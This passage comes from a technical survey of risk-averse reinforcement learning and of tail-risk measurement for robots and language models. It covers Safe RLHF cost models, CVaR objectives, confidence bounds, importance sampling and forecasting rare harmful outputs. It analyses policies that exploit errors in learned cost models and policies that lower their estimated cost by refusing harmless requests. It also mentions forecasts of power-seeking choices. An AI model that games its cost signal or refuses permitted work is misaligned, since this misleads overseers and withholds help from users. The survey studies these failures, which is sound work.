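| Hopper, varied data | 51.4 | 30.5 | not tested | 35.5 |
| Walker2d, varied data | 46.0 | 30.9 | not tested | 29.9 |
| Walker2d, data from one policy | 19.4 | training diverged | not tested | 48.2 |
| Walker2d, expert and weaker data | 10.8 | training diverged | not tested | 60.2 |

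Risk aversion helped, and in two of these cases it kept training from diverging. But the last two rows suggest that it cannot replace staying close to the data. Currency exchange is also a poor test of protection against model error, because 1R2R scored 61.3 with a single model, almost as much as with five models. Aversion to chance explains most of the gain there, and it lowered the mean return from 99.7 to 78.8.

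For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues chose α and the number of simulated steps by testing policies in the real environment. They tuned the competing algorithms similarly, but a designer who cannot experiment would have to choose these settings without such tests.

### When disagreement does not mean danger

Penalizing disagreement can steer a planner toward predictable accidents. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that used 32 distance sensors to navigate among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions by their cost plus one of several risk measures. Each collision rate comes from 200 episodes.

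| Added to the planner's cost | Collisions, small weight | Collisions, large weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 30% | 34% |
| Output of a collision predictor trained on past episodes | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Closest predicted distance to an obstacle | 4% | 1% |

The collision rate was 26% with nothing added and 34% with the disagreement penalty. Wang attributes the increase to the planner choosing predictable routes that passed close to obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and danger was only about 0.11. Part of the increase could be chance, since it is less than twice its standard error if the two sets of episodes are treated as independent. It is clearer that the penalty failed to reduce collisions, especially since the other measures reduced them by a large amount. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot cannot observe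 everything and costs change abruptly, and says that uncertainty penalties work better in fully observed, smooth environments.

Wang's experiment is evidence against penalizing disagreement about future states, but it did not test using the CVaR of predicted costs. If models disagree about where a robot will stop on an empty floor, a disagreement penalty makes that route less attractive. CVaR does not, because every model predicts a cost of zero, so it responds more directly to danger.

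### Errors that all the models share

Dynamics models in an ensemble can share mistakes, as reward models and critics do. In 1R2R, every model predicts a normal distribution over next states. If a foot either grips the ground or slips completely, each model has to represent both outcomes with a single peak, which may lie at a half-slip that never happens.

Rigter and colleagues ran additional tests on six Walker2d datasets. Increasing the ensemble from 5 models to 15 lowered the average return over the worst tenth of episodes on five of the six. Drawing 50 possible next states instead of 10 lowered it on four. Training the policy only on simulated data lowered it on all six, in one case from 46.0 to 1.8, so risk aversion alone did not make the simulations safe to train on. They suggest that real data help offset errors in the models, and that the normal distributions may be one source of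 those errors. The tests do not separate shared errors from other causes, but shared errors would explain why adding models did not help.

Correcting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. *RENEW* uses preference data to repair a model that a policy has exploited. The collision predictor in Wang's experiment learned from recorded accidents, so it could flag a dangerous action even when all the dynamics models agreed on the next state. The two distance-based measures would have been less useful against a shared error because they rely on the model's own predictions of the sensor readings, which would give the wrong distance to the table if every model omitted it.

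## Harmfulness cost models for language models

Developers of language models train the cost model on human judgements, and its mistakes change what the policy learns to avoid. If they use the same cost model to evaluate the finished policy, the evaluation repeats those mistakes.

### How Safe RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that a learned reward model scores highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, raters have to weigh one against the other. A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime, for example, is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements:

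1. Raters label each response as harmful or harmless. A response counts as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm.
2. Raters compare responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the harm labels.
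4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize mean reward while keeping mean cost below a limit.

Bradley–Terry comparisons alone would leave the zero point of the cost undefined. The harm labels fix it, because training also fits this formula, where C is the cost of a response:

P(raters label the response harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of −3 means a 5% chance of a harmful label, 0 means 50% and 3 means 95%. If both responses in a pair have harmful labels, the model is trained to give both a cost above zero and the worse one a higher cost. Dai and colleagues also tried a cost signal from an ordinary safety classifier, which reduced harm much less, so the comparisons seem to add useful information about degrees of harm.

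Their original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response. Because that is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the mean instead. They update the Lagrange multiplier λ by

ln λ_new = ln λ + h · λ · (mean cost − limit)

where h is a step size and the mean cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

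### Results of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, using labels from 70 trained raters. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts to draw out harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose.

This is good evidence that training against a learned cost can reduce harm, because people judged the result. But the labels only record whether a response is harmful, so they don't show how severe the remaining harm was.

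The cost model was less reliable than the final result might suggest. The table gives its accuracy on test data from each round.

| Round | Picks the more harmful of two responses | Predicts the harm label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Part of the ranking error comes from the labels, since raters agreed with one another on only 66.5% of safety comparisons. In the third round, the cost model got about 14% of harm labels wrong. That error rate is nearly six times the final share of harmful responses, so the model's scores alone could not have measured that share reliably. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that costs fell after similar training, but it measured them with a learned cost model.

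### What a limit on mean cost hides

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses, of which 990 have a cost of −3 and 10 have a cost of 40. The mean cost is −2.57, which meets a limit of 0. With the first-round settings of λ = 1 and h = 0.01, the update lowers λ by about 2.5%, even though one response in 100 is severely harmful.

Now suppose the cost model saturates and scores the ten disasters at 8. This could happen because a cost of 8 already implies a 99.97% chance of a harmful label, so training on the labels would barely raise it further. In the second and third rounds, the training loss also included a small penalty on squared cost. At a cost of 8, the penalty's gradient, which lowers the cost, is hundreds of times as large as the label's gradient, which raises it. Comparisons between harmful responses can still raise the worst scores, but they have little effect once the model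 scores the worse response well above the other.

| Measure | With true costs | With saturated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.57 | −2.89 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1.3 | −1.9 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 40 | 8 |

At α = 0.01, the estimate is 80% too low but still exceeds the limit of 0. Updating with this estimate would raise λ by about 8%, whereas updating with the exact mean lowers λ.

The advantage of the rough tail estimate depends on α. At α = 0.1, the tail includes 90 ordinary responses, whose negative costs partly offset those of the ten disasters. The true CVaR is still over the limit, but the estimate falls under it because the scores saturate. Saturation also keeps the estimate at α = 0.01 at 8 even if the ten disasters become twice as bad.

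### A confidence bound on mean cost

A sample of responses can have a low mean cost by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. They split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train a candidate model under a stricter limit, which applies to its mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
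3. They compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's mean cost from the test prompts. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The designer chooses the largest acceptable probability of returning a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues report that, in experiments with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods.

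The guarantee covers the mean of the learned cost, so it does not control the tail. In the example with ten disasters, the costs have a standard deviation of 4.3. With 1,000 test responses, the 95% upper bound on the mean is −2.57 + 1.65 × 4.3/√1,000, or about −2.35, so the model passes easily.

The bound comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is approximately normally distributed. Rare disasters can break this assumption. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has a cost of 4,000 and the rest have a cost of −3. The true mean is about 1, which is over a limit of 0. But 37% of samples of 1,000 responses contain no disaster, and in those samples the language model passes a test it should pass at most 5% of the time. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need the normal approximation but requires known bounds on the cost. Neither version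 can correct errors in the cost model. If the cost model scored that disaster at 8, the true mean of the learned cost would be below 0, and the guarantee would hold even though the language model still produced the disaster just as often.

HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so nothing fixes the zero point. Subtracting 5 from every score would turn a mean cost of 3 into −2 without changing how well the model fits the comparisons. A guarantee that the mean cost is below zero therefore means little unless the designer checks what zero represents, for example by comparing scores with harm labels.

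### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR during training. Its algorithm generates a batch of responses and scores them with an existing reward model. It trains on the whole batch at first, so that the language model learns what a good response looks like, and then gradually narrows training to the lowest-scoring share α. This gradual narrowing might have helped the CVaR-weighted agents in the network-defence simulation.

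The main tests of the method used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to give negative film reviews positive endings and toxic comments non-toxic ones. Public sentiment and toxicity classifiers scored the results. The table shows the average score on the worst-scoring prompts, and higher is better.

| Task | Supervised training only | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
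| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks were much larger than the variation among three training runs, but the gain on film reviews was only about twice its standard error. A single run on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

These figures average over the responses to the worst prompts, so they are not a CVaR of responses. A rare terrible response to an ordinary prompt would not count toward them. The tests of different settings also used α between 0.2 and 0.4, far from the extreme tail.

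One sample response shows the risk of relying on a classifier. The prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts the rest of the review. The classifier scored this continuation 0.69 and the one from ordinary RLHF −1.50.

### One model for many values of α

A medical assistant may need a smaller α than a tool for writing fiction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so the operator can change α without retraining. A second network learns the threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and α. Most of the language model's weights are the same for every α, and the adjustable part adds about 1% more weights.

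Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. They trained with five values of α and tested with values between them. For the harmfulness task, they measured cost with the Safe RLHF project's unified cost model, where lower costs are better.

| Policy | CVaR of cost at α = 0.2 | CVaR of cost at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.9 | −5.6 | −8.7 |
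| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.1 | −8.5 | −9.1 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at the tested α | −8.6 | −9.2 |
| Single model with α as an input | −8.5 | −9.2 |

Training on a small tail lowered the estimated tail cost considerably, and the single model did almost as well as models trained separately for each α. But the task rewards only low estimated harm, so a policy could score well by refusing requests or writing harmless nonsense.

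Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on learned reward and cost models, and that training could exploit errors in them. To check their results, they had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses. At α = 0.2, it rated the separately trained model safer than the single one in 56% of comparisons, although the cost model had scored the two almost equally. But win rates don't measure how bad the worst responses are. For future work, they suggest asking people to score several responses to each prompt, then averaging the worst scores.

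Their theory shows that the algorithm converges to a stationary point and that good performance at the trained values of α carries over to values in between. Both results take the learned reward as given.

The objective also computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, which hides a rare dangerous prompt just as the mean cost does. Suppose 999 prompts always lead to a response with a cost of −3 and one prompt always leads to a response with a cost of 40. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is −2.96 at every α, although CVaR over all responses is 40 at α = 0.001.

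Pooling responses from different prompts, as risk-averse RLHF does, would put that prompt in the tail. But pooling requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and comparisons within each prompt don't provide them. Per-prompt CVaR doesn't need comparable scores, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. A designer who wants to find rare dangerous prompts therefore needs harm labels or some other common scale.

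### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a policy's costs with that of a reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any quantile, the reference cost distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over the new one. Every spectral risk measure, including the mean and CVaR, is then no higher for the new policy.

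Their algorithm, RAD, turns this idea into a constraint:

1. It samples responses from both policies, scores them with the cost model and sorts the scores.
2. At each quantile where the new policy has a lower cost, it records the difference. It counts the other quantiles as zero.
3. It requires the weighted average of these differences to be at least 10.

Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and weighting only the worst tenth of outcomes corresponds to CVaR at α = 0.1. Other versions use weights that rise smoothly toward the worst outcomes.

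The constraint does not guarantee dominance because it counts quantiles that get worse as zero. Suppose the reference policy has 990 responses at −3 and 10 at 40, and the new policy has 990 at −15 and 10 at 300. The average difference is 11.9 with equal weights and 10.8 with CVaR weights, so the new policy satisfies both versions of the constraint. But its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 16.5, compared with 1.3 for the reference. The paper's theorem guarantees the full improvement only if no quantile gets worse, which, according to the paper, is typically almost true by the end of training. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so a reference with a CVaR of 40 could lead to a policy with a CVaR of 30.

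The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with RAD and with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to score responses to familiar types of prompt. For unfamiliar types, they used prompts from HarmBench, which are designed to draw out harmful responses, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of two responses was less harmful. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Safe responses, according to the cost model | Judged safer than Safe RLHF | Tied | Judged less safe |
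|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

According to the cost model, the CVaR version also had a lower average tail cost than Safe RLHF and a higher mean cost, as expected from its objective. Its advantage was much smaller under the separate judge, with a win rate only 3.7 percentage points above its loss rate, which is less than the variation among runs. The power-weighted version had the clearest advantage.

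Prompts and evaluators changed together, so the results don't show whether the smaller advantage comes from unfamiliar prompts or from errors in the cost model. The judge also recorded which response was less harmful but not by how much, so no independent measurement shows that RAD reduced the severity of the worst responses.

### Unfamiliar prompts, languages and long conversations

Safe RLHF provides the strongest hint that harder prompts reduce a cost model's accuracy. Accuracy on harm labels fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, when researchers added prompts written to expose weaknesses. The second-round responses also came from a model that had already learned to avoid much harm, so the remaining harmful ones were probably harder to recognize. Each round had its own cost model and test data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar prompts.

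Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a cost model misses harmful responses or flags harmless ones. A model with 86% accuracy on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses makes 280 errors. All 280 could be harmful responses that it passed, which would be a serious failure for a tail-risk objective. They could also all be harmless responses that it flagged, which would mostly reduce helpfulness, or a mixture of the two.

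The accuracy figures also cover a narrow range of use. Dai and colleagues required their raters to be proficient in English, so the figures provide little evidence about accuracy in other languages. They also limited the method to single exchanges and trained the cost model on texts of at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. In a long conversation, a request may be harmful only because of something the user wrote much earlier, and a cost model that receives only the latest exchange cannot detect this. The risk-averse RLHF experiments used even shorter texts, with prompts of at most 64 tokens and responses of at most 48.

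A separate language model can judge new prompts cheaply, but if it learned from human judgements similar to those used to train the cost model, it may misjudge the same responses.

### Excess refusals

A policy can easily lower its estimated cost by refusing to answer. Safe RLHF discourages needless refusals through the reward model, which scores a refusal as unhelpful. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives a good answer to a harmless question about medicines a cost of 2, and gives a refusal a cost of −6. If the answer has a reward of 5 and the refusal a reward of 1, the refusal scores higher on the training objective once λ exceeds 0.5.

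A limit on mean cost can cause refusals even without such a mistake. Dai and colleagues set the limit at −3 in the second and third rounds. The policy with 990 responses at a cost of −3 and 10 at a cost of 40 has a mean cost of −2.57, so it must lower its total cost by 430 to meet that limit. If a refusal costs −8, the policy could do this by refusing 9 of the 10 harmful requests, or by refusing 86 harmless ones and still giving all 10 harmful responses.

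Saturated scores can make refusing harmless requests more attractive to the policy than refusing harmful ones. Suppose refusing a harmful request loses 12 points of reward, because the reward model rates the detailed answer as very helpful, and refusing a harmless request loses 3. With correct costs, each point of lost reward lowers cost by 4 if the policy refuses harmful requests and by about 1.7 if it refuses harmless ones. If the cost model scores the disasters at 8 instead of 40, the reduction from refusing harmful requests drops to about 1.3 per point. The policy then gives up less reward for the same reduction in cost by refusing harmless requests.

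A limit on CVaR at α = 0.01 removes this incentive, because refusing ordinary harmless requests does not change the worst 1% of responses. But it pushes the policy harder to change harmless answers that the cost model scores as disasters. If ten safe answers about medicines get the same score of 8 as the ten saturated disasters, the scores provide no basis for fixing the real disasters first.

The experiments provide some evidence of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. When Dai and colleagues replaced λ with a fixed weight of 5 or more on cost, the policy became safer but less helpful, while the adjustable λ gave a better balance. In the RAD experiments, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on helpfulness less than half the time, according to the reward model used in training. A low helpfulness score can result from a refusal or from a vague or poorly written answer, so these scores don't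 show how many harmless requests a model refused. Measuring that requires a set of requests that people have judged harmless, including some that resemble harmful ones.

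## Finding and testing rare states deliberately

Many of the errors in learned cost estimates are caused by a shortage of data from the tail. Designers can reduce this shortage by seeking out or creating dangerous conditions when they test and train policies.

### The limit of plain testing

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A designer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails.

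Such a bound may still be too loose for a tail measure. If a failure has a cost of 1,000 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.01. Showing that CVaR is at most 25 would take about 12,000 trials without a failure.

Language models need much larger tests because people use them so often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that after a million responses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 5.3 per million. That figure matches a confidence level of 99.5%, and at 95% the bound would be 3 per million. At a billion queries a day, 3 per million is 3,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of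 magnitude in expected failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢFᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of the trial's conditions in ordinary use, p(xᵢ), divided by their probability in the test, q(xᵢ). The same weights can multiply the terms of the sample formula for CVaR.

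Suppose a delivery robot meets ice on 1% of trips and falls on 10% of those, but never falls otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.001. In 1,000 ordinary trips, the expected number of falls is one, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate is as large as the rate. If the designer puts ice on half of the test trips, the robot falls about 50 times. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 14% of that. Ordinary testing would need about 53,000 trips to be as precise.

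The benefit depends on knowing which conditions make failures more likely. If the robot were equally likely to fall in any weather, testing half the trips on ice would roughly double the variance compared with plain testing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found larger gains in its tests of language models where failures were more concentrated.

Importance sampling can also miss a kind of disaster. Suppose the robot always crashes in dense fog, which occurs on 0.1% of ordinary trips and raises the true failure rate from 0.001 to 0.002. If the test never includes fog, the estimate stays at 0.001, and its small standard error doesn't reflect the missing crashes. If fog has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per test trip, the estimate is correct on average but nearly useless. In 99% of tests with 1,000 trips, there is no fog and the estimate is about 0.001. In the rest, a single fog crash, with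 a weight of 100, raises the estimate to about 0.1. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can occur even when the test produces many more failures than ordinary use does.

### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

A designer who doesn't know which conditions are dangerous can train a model to predict them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. One agent in the paper, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Plain testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the agent's training took.

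That is also too few falls to train a predictor, so the researchers used data from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. The predictor estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the position of the humanoid's joints or the shape of a racetrack. It doesn't need to get the overall failure rate right, because if it overestimates every probability by the same factor, the ranking of conditions stays the same and the factor cancels in the weights.

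To find a failure, the algorithm draws many starting conditions and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling, oversampling conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk. This minimizes the variance of the estimate if the predictions are exact. The table shows how many episodes each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. An estimate counts as accurate if it falls within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

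| Goal | Task | Plain testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The gains are much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the probability of failure, because finding one failure is enough, while an accurate estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

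The predictor also helped choose between policies. Plain testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor quickly exposed the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the predictor underrates the risk of failure in some conditions, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest also running plain tests, and relying on those if they find several failures. They also tried a simpler approach, replaying the conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent this found no failures, although the agent still failed in other conditions. A designer who trains an agent on the failures a search has found therefore needs to test it in new conditions.

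### Blindness to success

Collecting more dangerous episodes is not always enough to train a good policy. CVaR training usually learns only from the worst share α of each batch, as in the network-defence simulation. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this discards most of the data. It also discards the episodes in which the policy did well, a problem they call blindness to success.

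They demonstrate it with a maze like the one McCarthy and colleagues used, where a guard sometimes watches the shorter of two routes. Here the guard appears in 20% of episodes and then takes 32 points on average. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The long route is better at α = 0.05. During training, the standard algorithm took the long route in up to half the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them.

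In most batches, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and all had the same return, −32. The algorithm weights each episode in the tail by how far its return falls below the edge of the tail. Here that distance was zero, so the policy stopped changing. If a share β of episodes, larger than α, all have the lowest return, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

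where N is the number of episodes per batch. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound further, because they make it less likely that a better episode enters the tail by chance.

Their remedy, CeSoR, changes both the conditions and the objective:

1. It runs 20% of episodes under ordinary conditions and the rest under conditions from an adjustable sampler.
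2. It finds the worst episodes and shifts the sampler toward the conditions in which they occurred. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events.
3. It trains the policy on the worst episodes, with importance weights. The share it uses starts at 100% and falls to α over the first 80% of training.

In the maze, CeSoR learned the long route. When training started with a large α but did not use the sampler, the policy was not cautious enough and took the short route. With the sampler but without the large initial α, the algorithm did not learn from successful episodes.

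CeSoR also did well in two less artificial tasks. In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's tail cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse in the tail than an algorithm that ignored risk. In a task about allocating computer servers, CeSoR usually kept five servers running and added more at peak times, while the standard CVaR algorithm always ran eight.

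The designer must be able to control the training conditions and choose in advance which of them to vary. Greenberg and colleagues also limit the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. The lower limit gives too much weight to conditions that are tested far more often than they occur, which may be acceptable in training but not in measurement. In the ice example, raising the weight of each fall from 0.02 to the minimum of 0.2 would make the estimated failure rate ten times too high.

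### Learning from every episode

When the designer can't control the conditions, an algorithm can still make better use of the episodes it has. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR equals the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Their objective is a weighted sum of the two expressions:

(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · (average VaR over levels from 0 to α)

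The weight ω changes how the algorithm learns without changing the value of the objective. The CVaR term uses only the worst episodes, which at α = 0.1 means two from a batch of 20. The second term can use every step of all 20 episodes, because quantiles, unlike whole-episode CVaR, can be optimized with a form of Bellman update.

Luo and Delage tested this on a maze, a lunar lander and a balancing pendulum, with ten training runs each. All three tasks had a region with very noisy rewards that a cautious policy should avoid. In the maze, the standard CVaR algorithm failed to learn a reasonable policy, while theirs quickly settled on the safe route. On the lander, only their algorithm learned to land almost always on the side without noise. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge to the best policy. Every visit to the risky region produced noisy rewards, so the tests are weak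 evidence of how the algorithm handles disasters that rarely appear in any batch.

An earlier method, from *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024), weights each cost by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail. Two episodes that begin identically therefore give the same learning signal for their shared beginning, even if only one ends badly. But the prediction is itself a learned estimate. In Luo and Delage's tests, the method failed in the maze and on the lander, and they suggest that the predictor was hard to learn in the maze. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) extends the idea to algorithms that learn action values, and varies the agent's caution during training to counter blindness to success.

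### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A language model's answers vary, so even a query it nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance for each query in a small test and extrapolates to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. Like the generalized Pareto method, this method relies on extreme value theory. It assumes that −log p shrinks as a power of n, where p is the chance of a harmful response for the most dangerous 1 in n queries, and fits the relationship to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

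For example, suppose the chance is 10⁻⁶ for the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in n, the chance is about 0.2% for 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for 1 in 100,000.

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances so they could compare forecasts with observed results in larger sets of queries. They also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power. The table gives the average gap between forecast and observed values in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of 10. The alternative method fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

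| What they forecast | Error, fit to the most dangerous queries | Error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

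When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. It is useful for spotting a risk that a small test would miss, but a single forecast can be badly wrong.

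Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same distribution of queries. Real users may ask different questions, and attackers adapt to the model's refusals.

Later work tries to measure such small probabilities more directly, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has a dangerous opening, and 1 in 1,000 of those ends harmfully. Plain sampling needs about 3 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. But 10,000 openings would include about ten dangerous ones, and sampling 1,000 continuations of each would produce about ten harmful endings in total. The method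 uses signals from inside the language model to judge which openings are dangerous, so a harmful response with an innocent-looking opening gets no extra effort.

Comparing the accuracy of these methods is also hard. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes scoring rules designed for rare events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

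### What targeted data cannot supply

Extra data from the tail corrects a cost model only if someone can label it. If a learned cost model detects only half of the robot's falls, importance sampling will estimate a failure rate of 0.0005 instead of the true 0.001, no matter how many icy trips the designer adds.

Some disasters are too dangerous to produce just to label them. Nobody can safely check whether a language model's instructions for a biological weapon would work. In their most realistic test, Jones and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. This method would flag a warning that used the keyword and miss instructions that avoided it. A simulator can produce crashes safely, but it gives the right cost only if it models the crash correctly. Other harms, such as those from poor medical advice, may appear only years later.

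Targeted testing also requires some idea of what to target. CeSoR varies only the conditions its designer chose, and the failure predictor learns from earlier agents' failures. Plain testing doesn't require such an idea, because the 3/n rule covers every kind of failure at once, as long as the trials resemble real use and someone recognizes a failure when it happens. In the fog example, 3,000 ordinary trips have a 95% chance of including a crash in fog, even if nobody thought to test for it. A designer can therefore reserve part of the budget for ordinary trips. But if an unforeseen failure occurs only once in a million trips, it would take about 3 million trips to have the same chance of seeing it.
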